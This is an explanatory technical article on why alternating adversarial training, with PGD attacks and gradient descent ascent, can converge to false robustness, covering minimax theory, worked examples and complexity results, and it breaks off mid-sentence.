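# Why alternating adversarial optimisation can miss the true worst case

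## The min-max problem and how alternating training works

Robust optimisation is the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst conditions they may meet, not only under average ones. For example, an engineer must design an aircraft before anyone knows the weather it will fly through. The mathematics goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recall in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Machine-learning researchers now use it to make neural networks more resistant to inputs that someone has altered on purpose.

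A common approach to a min-max problem is to alternate two searches. One, the adversary, looks for conditions that make the system fail. The other, the defender, changes the system to cope with whatever the adversary found. Both searches are usually local, meaning that each repeatedly makes the small change that helps its side most. The process can therefore stop where no small change helps either side, even though a much worse attack exists in a region the adversary never searched. The result is false robustness, where the measured worst-case loss or attack success rate is well below what a better search would find.

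### The formulation

Write x for the defender's choice, y for the adversary's choice, and f(x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the system does worse. The defender wants to solve

min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

It is easiest to read this from the inside out. For a fixed x, the adversary goes through a set Y of allowed moves and picks the y that makes the loss largest. That largest value is the true worst-case loss of x:

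φ(x) = max over y in Y of f(x, y).

The defender then picks the x with the smallest φ(x). *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) calls this x, paired with its worst y, a global minimax point. Such a point exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets.

The order of the minimisation and maximisation matters. Take the loss f(x, y) = sin(x + y). If the defender chooses x first, the adversary can always choose y to make the loss 1. If the adversary chooses y first, the defender can always choose x to make the loss −1. The two values agree when f is convex in x and concave in y, but the losses of neural networks are neither, so we have to specify who moves second. In the problems considered here, the adversary does, because it sees the finished system and can tailor an attack to it.

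Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, give a flying robot as an everyday case. The choice x is a list of waypoints together with the settings of the controller that steers between them. The adversary's y is the force of the wind. A simulator flies the plan through the wind and returns a loss, which is low when the robot reaches its goal and clears every obstacle by a good margin, with a small charge for heavy use of the controls. A route that squeezes past a tower may be excellent in still air and still have a terrible φ(x), because one gust from one side is enough. (Their displayed formula has the max outside the min, but their text makes clear that the planner commits before the wind does.)

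Designers sometimes replace the maximum with a short fixed list of scenarios. *Robust Co-design Optimisation for Agile Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) describes small aircraft optimised over five disturbed scenarios: two levels of error in the design parameters, wind alone, and wind combined with each level of error. This approach takes little computation and is often sensible, but it does not search for the wind that would hurt a particular design most.

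In the machine-learning case, x is the weights of an image classifier and y is a change to the pixels of a picture. Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change every pixel by at most ε. They set ε to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The defender minimises the average of the worst losses across all the pictures. The adversary's y is then a collection of changes, one per picture, and the adversary can search for each change independently.

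### One round of the loop

Adversarial training, the standard form of alternating optimisation for classifiers, repeats the following steps. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes them in much the same way.

1. Hold the current weights x still and draw a small batch of training pictures.
2. For each picture, start the inner search at some allowed change y, often a random one.
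3. Climb: compute how the loss responds to small changes in y, move y in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat for a set number of steps.
4. Hand the result, ŷ, to the defender by adding it to the picture and keeping the correct label.
5. Hold ŷ still and move x a small step in the direction that lowers the average of f(x, ŷ) over the batch. Then return to the start with the new x and a new batch.

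Versions of the loop differ mainly in how long each side works before the other takes over. In gradient descent ascent (GDA), the adversary takes one or a few uphill steps for each downhill step by the defender. Dawson and Fan describe the opposite extreme, in which each side optimises until it can improve no further before the other takes over. If such a scheme converges, it does so at a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change while the other stays fixed.

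Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies treating ŷ as fixed in the last step, even though the worst y changes when x changes. Suppose f varies smoothly with x and a single y* attains the maximum at the current x. Then the gradient of φ at x equals the gradient of f(x, y*) with y* held fixed. The defender can therefore find the worst attack, hold it fixed, and differentiate as in ordinary training.

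The theorem needs the true maximiser, however, and a local search is not guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues point out that any local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set of attacks, so the theorem applies to that set and the update makes progress against an adversary confined to it. But the defender wants progress against the whole of Y, and the same update can increase the worst-case loss there. Suppose that the loss, as a function of y, has two peaks, one of height 2 − x and the other of height 3 + x. At x = 0 the search finds the peak of height 2 and misses the peak of height 3. The defender therefore raises x to 1. This lowers the known peak from 2 to 1, which the training log records as an improvement, but it raises the other peak, and therefore φ, from 3 to 4.

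*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the same warning in general form, stating that the defender's update can be misleading if the inner solution is far from optimal. In practice, people make little effort to avoid this and stop the inner search after a few steps.

### The PGD attack

For images, the inner search is usually the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss, by descending the negative of the loss. It works as follows.

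1. Choose a random starting change in which no pixel moves by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which takes one pass forward and one pass backward through the network.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel up or down by a fixed step α accordingly.
4. If a pixel has now moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
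5. Repeat from the gradient computation until the attack has taken K steps, and return the final change.

Each step replaces y with Π(y + α · sign(∇f)), where ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to y and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. A single step of size ε from the unaltered picture is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues take 40 steps of size 0.01. Each pixel's perturbation can therefore change by at most 0.4 during a run, but the allowed range, from −0.3 to 0.3, is 0.6 wide. A perturbation that starts near one end cannot reach the other, so the starting point limits where a run can finish, whatever the shape of the loss surface.

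The choice of how many attack steps to use depends mostly on the available computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training against a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step needs about as much as a weight update. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that training one CIFAR-10 model took 55 minutes without attacks and 2,027 minutes with ten-step attacks, including 1,813 minutes to generate the attacks.

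This computational burden explains the interest in continuing an attack from where it last stopped. In the plain version of the loop, the search restarts at a random point each time a picture comes up. Shafahi and colleagues instead use one backward pass to update both the weights and the attack, and train on the same batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up. The attack left over from one batch is the starting point for the next, even though the pictures are different. *Fast is better than free* (2020) confirms that the method does not reset the attack between batches. The method remains in use, and *SORA* (2026) includes it in a comparison of fast training methods, with eight repetitions per batch.

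Zheng and colleagues save the adversarial change they found for each picture and resume from it in the next epoch, the next full pass through the training data. The network changes only a little between epochs, so the old attack stays mostly effective. On CIFAR-10, an attack that took one step per epoch for ten epochs reached the same loss as a twelve-step attack from scratch. Early in training, however, the weights change too fast for old attacks to stay useful, so the method discards the saved changes at regular intervals and starts again.

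In a restart, the adversary runs the whole search again from a new point and keeps whichever result has the higher loss. This can find a different slope, whereas continuing a search takes it further up the same slope but does little to find another. Mądry and colleagues skip restarts during training, reasoning that each picture gets a new random start in every epoch anyway, but use up to 20 when they test a finished MNIST network. Spreading starts over epochs is not quite the same as restarting, because the defender changes between starts and is never trained on the worst of several attacks on one version of itself.

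### Why the search can only under-report

Whatever method produced ŷ, and however badly it worked, one inequality holds as long as ŷ belongs to Y:

f(x, ŷ) ≤ φ(x).

The right-hand side is the largest loss over all allowed moves, and ŷ is one of those moves. The best result from a thousand restarts is still one allowed move, so its loss is still a lower bound on φ(x). The bound may be tight, but the search alone does not prove that it is.

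Errors in the inner search can therefore only make the model look more robust than it is. For accuracy, the inequality reverses, so measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small MNIST classifier that gets 2.8% of test pictures wrong under a PGD attack. The attack found a harmful change for each of those pictures, but its failure to find one for the other 97.2% doesn't prove that none exists.

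Besides local search, the tutorial covers two other approaches. Exact combinatorial methods compute φ(x), but they are far too slow to run for every picture in every round of training. Convex relaxations replace the problem with an easier one whose answer is a provable upper bound on φ(x). *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the exact inner problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, so practical attacks approximate the solution.

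An under-estimate of φ(x) can do more harm in training than in a one-off test, because the defender minimises the under-estimate. The measured loss equals φ(x) minus the gap left by the search, so the defender can reduce it by lowering φ(x) or by widening the gap. Both look the same in the log. The tutorial mentions that the gap can widen if the search always starts from the same point, because the network may learn a loss surface that is nearly flat there and steep close by. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attacker to harmful inputs that still exist. Random starts are a common precaution against it.

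Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their searches do not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. They conjecture that attackers who rely on gradients will not find such peaks either. That may be a reasonable standard for security in practice, but it concerns what attackers can do and leaves φ(x) unknown.

### Four causes of false robustness

A measured loss can be too low for different reasons. Several of them may affect the same system at once, and fixing one may not fix the others.

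1. The search stops at a local peak. The attack runs against the current system, with the right loss and the right set Y, but the climb ends on a lower hill than the highest one. More restarts or a different search algorithm may find the higher hill.

2. The attacks are fixed or out of date. Someone wrote them down in advance, or generated them against an earlier version of the system, and the defender has since learned to handle those particular cases. Running the same attack method afresh against the current system would give a higher loss.

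3. The two players chase each other and old weaknesses return. Each update answers the opponent's latest move and undoes the answer to an earlier one. GDA can settle into a repeating cycle of this kind instead of a single point, as Jin and colleagues note. The sign to look for is that attacks from earlier rounds start working again.

4. The attack uses the wrong loss or too narrow a family of attacks. PGD climbs the cross-entropy because the quantity people care about, whether the label is wrong, changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow; an attack can raise the cross-entropy without flipping the label, and so overlook a change that would flip it. The family is too narrow if Y leaves out things that real opponents can do. In that case even an exact value of φ(x) understates the danger, and no amount of searching inside Y will reveal it.

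## What alternating gradient updates converge to

An attack search that stops at a poor local maximum does lasting harm only if training then converges there. Whether it does depends on the pairs (x, y) at which both players stop moving. Researchers define these pairs in several ways, which differ on whether the players consider only small moves or all moves, and on whether the adversary may respond after the defender moves.

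### Nash and minimax points

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*) at which neither player can gain by changing its own choice, by however much, while the other stays put:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every allowed x and y.

A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequalities for all x and y within some small distance δ of the pair. If f is smooth, curvature gives a test. Call a pair stationary if the slope of f is zero in both x and y, and write f_xx and f_yy for the second derivatives. A stationary pair is a strict local Nash equilibrium if

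f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0,

so that the loss curves upwards in the defender's direction and downwards in the adversary's. (When x and y have many components, these derivatives are matrices, and the conditions become positive definite and negative definite.)

These definitions come from games in which both players move at once. Jin and colleagues argue that they are wrong for adversarial training, where the adversary moves second. A Nash equilibrium may also not exist. For example, the loss sin(x + y) has none, because it is stationary only at its peaks and troughs. At a peak the defender can lower the loss by moving, and at a trough the adversary can raise it.

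A global minimax point differs on the right-hand side:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′).

If the defender switches to another x, the adversary can choose a new attack y′ against it. This makes x* the choice with the lowest true worst-case loss φ.

Jin and colleagues' own proposal is a local version of this. A pair is a local minimax point if there is some δ₀ > 0 and a function h(δ), which shrinks to zero as δ does, such that for every δ up to δ₀ and all x and y within δ of the pair

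f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′).

The defender may move by δ and the adversary may reply by moving up to h(δ). The two distances can differ, because a small change in the model may call for a larger change in the attack. The curvature test for a stationary pair becomes

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − (f_xy)²/f_yy > 0,

where f_xy measures how the slope in one variable changes with the other. Since f_yy is negative, the second term adds to the first, and its size reflects how much the adversary gains by replying. Take f = −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0). With y fixed at 0, the defender can lower the loss by moving in either direction, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the adversary can reply with y = 2.5x, which turns the loss into 5.25x², and the defender would have done better to stay. The point is therefore a local minimax point. Every local Nash equilibrium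 is one too.

A global minimum is always a local minimum, but a global minimax point need not be locally optimal or even stationary. Jin and colleagues prove this with the loss 0.2xy − cos y, for x from −1 to 1 and y from −2π to 2π. At x = 0 the adversary has two equally good attacks, y = π and y = −π, each with loss 1. Raising x raises the peak near π and lowers the other, and lowering x does the reverse, so x = 0 is the best choice. It is not stationary, however, because the slope in x is 0.2y, which is about 0.63 at one peak and −0.63 at the other. A defender that updates against only the attack near π will keep lowering x until it reaches the edge at −1. There the peak near π has a loss of 0.39, while the one near −π has a loss of 1.65. The best x balances two distant attacks, so a local search that tracks only one of them moves x away from it.

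Local minimax points may also not exist. For example, the loss y² − 2xy has none on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, so a method that looks for them cannot find one there.

### Which points are stable under gradient descent ascent

Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent ascent (GDA) with an adversary whose step size is γ times the defender's. For small steps, this is much like the adversary taking γ ascent steps for each descent step by the defender. They ask which stationary points are stable, meaning that runs starting close enough converge to them. Stability matters because GDA from a random start almost never converges to an unstable point.

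Strict local Nash equilibria are stable for every γ, but other points can be stable as well. One of the paper's counterexamples, at γ = 1, is f = x² + 2xy + y²/2. With x = 0 the loss is y²/2, so at (0, 0) any change to the attack would raise the loss. GDA still spirals into this point, because whenever y drifts upwards, the defender's updates move x towards −y, which changes the adversary's gradient so that it pushes y back towards zero. If someone attacks the frozen model at x = 0 after training, the search climbs away from y = 0 at once.

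A faster adversary removes this particular problem. For the same f, the eigenvalues that determine stability show that (0, 0) stops being stable once γ exceeds 2. With the signs of the squared terms reversed, f = −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the origin is a local minimax point, and GDA moves away from it when γ is below 2 and converges to it when γ is above 2. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that as γ grows without limit, the stable points of GDA become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where the loss is flat to second order in some direction of y. This happens because a fast adversary has time to climb back to its local peak after each small change in x, so the defender is in effect doing gradient descent on the height of that peak.

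Under the theorem, every stable point of the updates is a local minimax point. The definition of a local minimax point covers only the adversary's replies near y*, so it excludes attacks at other peaks of the objective.

### A worked example

Consider the loss

f(x, y) = max{x² − y², (x − 3)² − (y − 4)²},

with x between −1 and 4 and y between −1 and 5. Whatever x is, the adversary has two peaks to choose from. One is at y = 0 and has height x². The other is at y = 4 and has height (x − 3)². The true worst-case loss is the higher of the two,

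φ(x) = max{x², (x − 3)²},

which is smallest at x = 1.5, where both peaks have height 2.25.

If training starts at (1, 0.5), the updates follow x² − y² alone, because that expression is the larger of the two there (0.75 versus −8.25). With a step size of 0.1 for both players, each round multiplies both x and y by 0.8.

| Rounds completed | x | y | Loss in the training log | True worst-case loss φ(x) |
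|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 7.14 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 8.37 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 8.93 |

The run converges to (0, 0), where f_xx = 2 and f_yy = −2, so the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. The reported loss there is 0, but the true worst-case loss φ is 9, at y = 4. The reported loss improved every round, while φ more than doubled over the whole run. Alternating updates can also get stuck at (3, 4), where the reported loss is again 0 and the attack y = 0 causes a loss of 9. φ is higher at x = 0 and x = 3 than anywhere between them.

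Speeding up the adversary does not help here, because (0, 0) is both a local minimax point and a local Nash equilibrium, and the adversary is already at a local maximum.

Restarting the inner search from a random y, with x fixed at 0, can help. A search that starts below y = 0.875 climbs to the harmless peak at 0, and one that starts above it climbs to the worse peak at 4. The harmless peak's basin, the set of starts that lead to it, covers 1.875 of the 6 units available. One uniform random start therefore misses the worse peak with probability 0.31, and five starts all miss it with probability 0.003.

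These odds are good because the worse peak happens to have the larger basin. If its basin filled only a millionth of the space, 1,000 restarts would all miss it about 99.9% of the time, and it would take nearly 700,000 restarts to have an even chance of finding it. Basin sizes in real image classifiers have to be measured, and Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments provide some evidence about them.

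Suppose the adversary always finds the worst attack, and the defender then minimises its loss against only that attack. At x = 0 the worst attack is y = 4, and the best reply is x = 3. At x = 3 the worst attack is y = 0, and the best reply is x = 0, so the defender alternates between 0 and 3 forever. Each reply cuts the loss on the latest attack from 9 to 0, but the worst-case loss φ stays at 9.

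Storing the attacks breaks the cycle. If the defender keeps both y = 0 and y = 4 and minimises the average loss over the two, it chooses x = 1.5, the best possible answer. But the result depends on the proportions stored. With three copies of y = 0 and one of y = 4, the average loss is lowest at x = 0.75, where it is 1.69, while the true worst-case loss is 5.06.

Game theory explains why equal proportions work. A player who randomises over choices uses a mixed strategy. If the loss is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded, a mixed equilibrium always exists and the order of play no longer matters, a result Jin and colleagues cite from older work. In the example, the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to play y = 0 half the time and y = 4 half the time, and the defender's best reply is x = 1.5. A store with one copy of each attack reproduces that mixture, but if the store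 holds attacks in proportion to how often a local search finds them, its mixture may be far from the equilibrium. The defender could instead minimise the largest loss over the store, which gives x = 1.5 however many copies of each attack it holds, but only if the search has found both attacks.

### Where Danskin's theorem stops applying

Danskin's theorem justifies the defender's update only at a true maximiser, and the worked example fails that condition from the start. At x = 1 the true maximiser is y = 4, where the slope in x is 2(x − 3) = −4, so the defender should raise x. But the search is near y = 0, where the slope is +2, so the defender lowers x. Training stops at (0, 0), where the slope the defender uses is zero but the slope of φ is −6.

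*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a suboptimal inner solution can yield a zero direction, after which descent cannot proceed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this gap in the theory but defends adversarial training because it works in practice, at least against the type of attack used in training. That is a fair reason to use the method as a heuristic, but not to believe that the reported loss is close to φ.

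Finding one true maximiser may not be enough, because there may be several. At x = 1.5 both y = 0 and y = 4 attain the maximum, and φ has a kink there with no single slope. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of the theorem for this case, for losses that are convex in x. The valid slopes of φ are all the weighted averages of the slopes at the maximisers. In the example they run from −3 to 3, and because this range includes zero, x = 1.5 is the minimum. A defender that uses only one of the two attacks gets a slope of 3 or −3 and moves away from the minimum.

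Ties can also cause a small step against a non-zero slope at a maximiser to raise φ, as Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that any such step lowers φ. Suppose the defender has two parameters and two attacks tie, with slopes (3, 1) and (−2, 1). A step against the first slope reduces the first loss but increases the second at a rate of 5, so φ rises. Lowering only the second parameter would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction, that approximates the direction of steepest descent using a finite sample of the maximisers.

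Minimising φ tends to produce exact ties between peaks, because the defender lowers the highest peak until another is level with it. Near such a tie, a finite step can overshoot in the same way.

Alternating updates are more reliable when the steps on x are small. Jin and colleagues prove that if each single gradient step on x follows an inner search that comes within ε of the true maximum, the procedure finds nearly stationary points of φ. They measure the slope on a smoothed version of φ, because φ itself may have kinks. The bound on the squared slope has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps and another, proportional to ε, that remains.

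In the worked example, gradient steps of size 0.1 against the true worst attack take x from 0 to 0.6, 1.08, 1.46 and 1.77. After that, x moves back and forth across 1.5 and stays within 0.3 of it, and smaller steps narrow this range. The adversary is the same one that drove the defender back and forth between 0 and 3, and the only difference is that the defender now moves less in each reply.

### Cycling against a perfect adversary

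In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) find the same kind of cycling in a linear classifier, which predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Feature i averages μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The defender chooses the weights to minimise the hinge loss, which penalises wrong and barely right answers, plus a penalty on large weights. The adversary may shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse the difference between its class averages.

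For a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss most, which depends only on the sign of the feature's weight. This formula is exact, so the adversary never misses the worst case. But Balcan and colleagues prove that if the defender fully optimises its response to each attack, the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep its sign from one round to the next.

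If a feature has μ = 0.01 and a positive weight, an adversary with ε = 0.02 shifts it down by 0.02 in class +1, so its average there becomes −0.01, and up by 0.02 in class −1. This reverses the feature's correlation with the class, so the defender fits the attacked data best with a negative weight. The adversary then reverses the shift, which raises the average in class +1 to 0.03. That is three times the true average, and the defender gives the feature a positive weight again.

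The weights do not necessarily shrink as training continues. The paper proves that training does not converge if there are enough non-robust features, the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the features' variances are bounded, and ε is more than twice each non-robust feature's average.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria share the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. In the equilibrium constructed in the proof, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μ_i, less than the maximum of ε. This makes the feature's average zero in both classes, so the defender has no reason to use it. With a weight of zero, every shift of that feature does equal harm, so the adversary has no reason to change either. Alternating replies never reach this equilibrium because, whenever the weight is not zero, the adversary's best reply is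 the full shift of ε, which makes the feature useful again with the opposite sign.

A defender can find the robust classifier by minimising φ directly. Balcan and colleagues substitute the formula for the worst attack into the loss before minimising it, so the attack changes with the weights. Each unit of weight on a feature then adds at most |μ_i| to the average margin, while the attack subtracts ε. For a non-robust feature, |μ_i| is less than ε, so putting weight on it reduces the average margin under attack.

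One experiment compared alternating training with direct minimisation on artificial data. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, about 2,000 weak features had μ = 0.01, and ε was 0.02. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation gave 70% on both, the accuracy that the robust feature alone allows.

The paper also reports an experiment with a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, with ε at 64 on the 255-point brightness scale. After ten rounds, direct minimisation had reached about 80% accuracy under attack and alternating training about 20%. The advantage of direct minimisation depended on how fully the defender replied to each attack. With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered alternating training's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage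 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. This fits the worked example, where small steps stay near the best x and full replies jump from one bad x to another.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. The theorems assume a linear model and players who both optimise fully in every round, which PGD and ordinary training may not do. The MNIST result suggests that short updates protect the defender, but it comes from one easy task with two classes.

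### Convergence to sets without stationary points

The simplest loss that causes cycling is the bilinear loss f = xy. With very small steps, GDA moves in a circle around (0, 0), because each player's slope depends on the other's position. These circles don't attract other runs, so a run that starts further out follows a wider circle. On other losses, a cycle can attract runs that start elsewhere.

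Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that small changes to such a loss can make matters worse. They relate a broad class of min-max algorithms, including leading methods and common heuristics, to a single continuous flow. They prove that, in general, the algorithms end up in sets within which the flow can travel from any point to any other if given arbitrarily small nudges. Such a set can be a single resting point or a loop. If the set is an attractor, meaning that the flow draws in everything nearby, the algorithms converge to it with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired. The algorithms also avoid the flow's unstable sets with probability 1.

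Some attractors contain no solution, or even a stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues construct two-dimensional examples with almost bilinear losses. A run caught in one of these attractors keeps moving, and more training brings it no closer to a stationary point. These examples cannot show how often this happens in large models, but they rule out a general guarantee that the algorithms the paper covers will reach a stationary point, even on very simple losses.

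### Training against the algorithm the adversary runs

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, avoid cycling by changing the problem. Since a real adversary can only run some affordable algorithm and take what it returns, they let the defender minimise the loss that this algorithm achieves. If the adversary has k search procedures A₁, …, A_k and keeps the best result, the new target is

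g(x) = the average, over the adversary's random choices, of max over i of f(x, A_i(x)).

The k procedures may be the same method started from different random points, so the formulation includes restarts.

Fiez and colleagues also have the defender differentiate through every step of the search, so that the gradient includes how a change in x affects the attack the algorithm will return, rather than treating the attack as fixed. This at most doubles the computation for each gradient. If the search procedures are smooth, meaning that their output and its rate of change do not change too abruptly with x, then gradient descent on g makes almost steady progress and cannot enter a limit cycle. It reaches a point where the slope, again measured on a smoothed version of the function, is at most ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴.

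The paper's simplest test is the Dirac-GAN, a toy version of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. Each network has a single parameter, and the loss is almost bilinear near the solution, so standard GDA circles the solution. Fiez and colleagues restart the adversary near zero before every defender update and give it ten steps of ascent. The defender then moves steadily to the solution. It still gets there, though more slowly, when its updates leave out the effect of x on the attack, so it is the restart that stops the cycling.

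In a test on MNIST with ten-step attacks, the full gradient also gave better accuracy under attack than the standard one.

The guarantee has practical limits, and all the experiments are small. For losses with no special structure, the constants that measure smoothness can grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, though the MNIST runs showed no such growth. Some projection-based algorithms do not meet the smoothness condition, so the MNIST test used gradient ascent without PGD's projection step.

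A more basic limit is that the target g is never larger than φ and can be much smaller. If the adversary in the worked example always starts its climb at y = 0.5, it reaches the peak at y = 0 for any x above −0.5. There g(x) is x², so minimising g leads the defender to x = 0, where φ is 9. The updates now converge reliably, but to a point as bad as before. If the adversary also climbs from y = 3.5 and keeps the better result, g equals φ over the relevant range and the defender ends at x = 1.5. This improvement comes entirely from the attack covering both peaks.

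### When local search is enough, and what this implies for large models

Local search gives the right worst-case loss if every local maximum over y is also a global one, because any peak the adversary reaches is then the highest. Jin and colleagues prove that if this holds for every x, and the loss curves downwards strongly enough around each maximum, the global minimax point is also a local minimax point. They note that other researchers have established these properties for several machine-learning problems, citing work on low-rank matrices and related problems. The defender's search may still stop at a poor x, but the worst-case loss found there will be correct. The worked example violates the condition everywhere except at x = 1.5, where the two peaks are equally high.

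None of these works proves that the condition holds for attacks on a deep network. Several of the theorems also assume smoother losses than real networks have. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extends the tests for local minimax points to losses with kinks and to constrained choices, which brings the theory closer to practice, but the tests still examine only the neighbourhood of one candidate pair.

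For large models, the theory is most useful for showing which inferences are invalid. A plateau in the training loss does not put an upper limit on φ, and neither does a proof that the run reached a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point. But a two-dimensional example shows only that failure is possible. How often it happens in a network with billions of parameters depends on the number of peaks, their heights and the sizes of their basins, which the theorems do not provide.

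## How hard the worst case is to compute

If alternating training fails because its searches are local, an obvious remedy is a better search. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, limits what this remedy can do. The limits differ between three tasks:

- finding the worst attack y on a fixed x, and with it the value of φ(x);
- finding the x with the lowest φ(x), which is the global minimax point;
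- finding a local equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains much by a small move.

Here, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

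### Attacking a fixed network

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to such a network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the input and the resulting output.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "b is false" becomes 1 − b. If the three parts of a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute

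1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one part holds and 0 if none does. The sum over n clauses is n exactly when all of them hold. An algorithm that could always tell whether some input brings the output to n would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

The argument fails for inputs strictly between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and the output is n, whatever the puzzle. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude such inputs, but these units also accept 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the proof admits solutions that correspond to no true-or-false assignment, and they repair it, so the theorem still holds. One test that works is to require |a − ½| = ½, which two ReLU units can compute and only 0 and 1 satisfy.

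Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to the network's n ReLU units, which can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. For any one pattern, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the problem efficiently. The problem is therefore easy if n stays below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier changes its answer anywhere within a given distance of a given input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that maximising the loss for a single picture over a box of allowed changes, which gives φ(x), is NP-hard for some settings of the weights.

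A PGD attack with a feasible number of restarts is an efficient randomised algorithm. Unless every problem in NP has such an algorithm, PGD must miss harmful inputs on some networks. The same is true of any equally efficient replacement for PGD.

### Finding the most robust network

The defender's problem appears to be harder still. Marro and Lombardi ask whether a ReLU network's weights can be chosen, from an allowed set, so that the network gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of one input. The weights must be restricted because otherwise a network that gives every input the same label would be a trivial solution. They prove that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any NP question in a single step.

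Deciding whether an attack exists is a problem in NP, because one harmful input is enough, while deciding whether a defence exists is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, because some setting of the weights must make *every* nearby input harmless. Researchers conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, a defender would have no efficient method that works for every network, even with a perfect adversary that answered instantly.

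Even without neural networks, finding a global minimax point is at least as hard as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function g, because f(x, y) could equal g(x), in which case the adversary's choice of y has no effect. Similarly, if f(x, y) = g(y), the adversary has to find the highest point of g.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case, and that the proofs use networks built to compute logical formulas, which may be unlikely to arise in training. They argue by analogy that the results are still relevant in practice, because puzzles of the form "there exists a choice such that for all replies" are much harder for existing solvers than plain satisfiability puzzles. The analogy is suggestive, but there are simpler possible explanations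 for the broken defences, including weak testing by the people who proposed them.

### Approximate local equilibria

Since global answers are out of reach in general, it is natural to ask for less. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, define an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium as an allowed pair (x*, y*) such that

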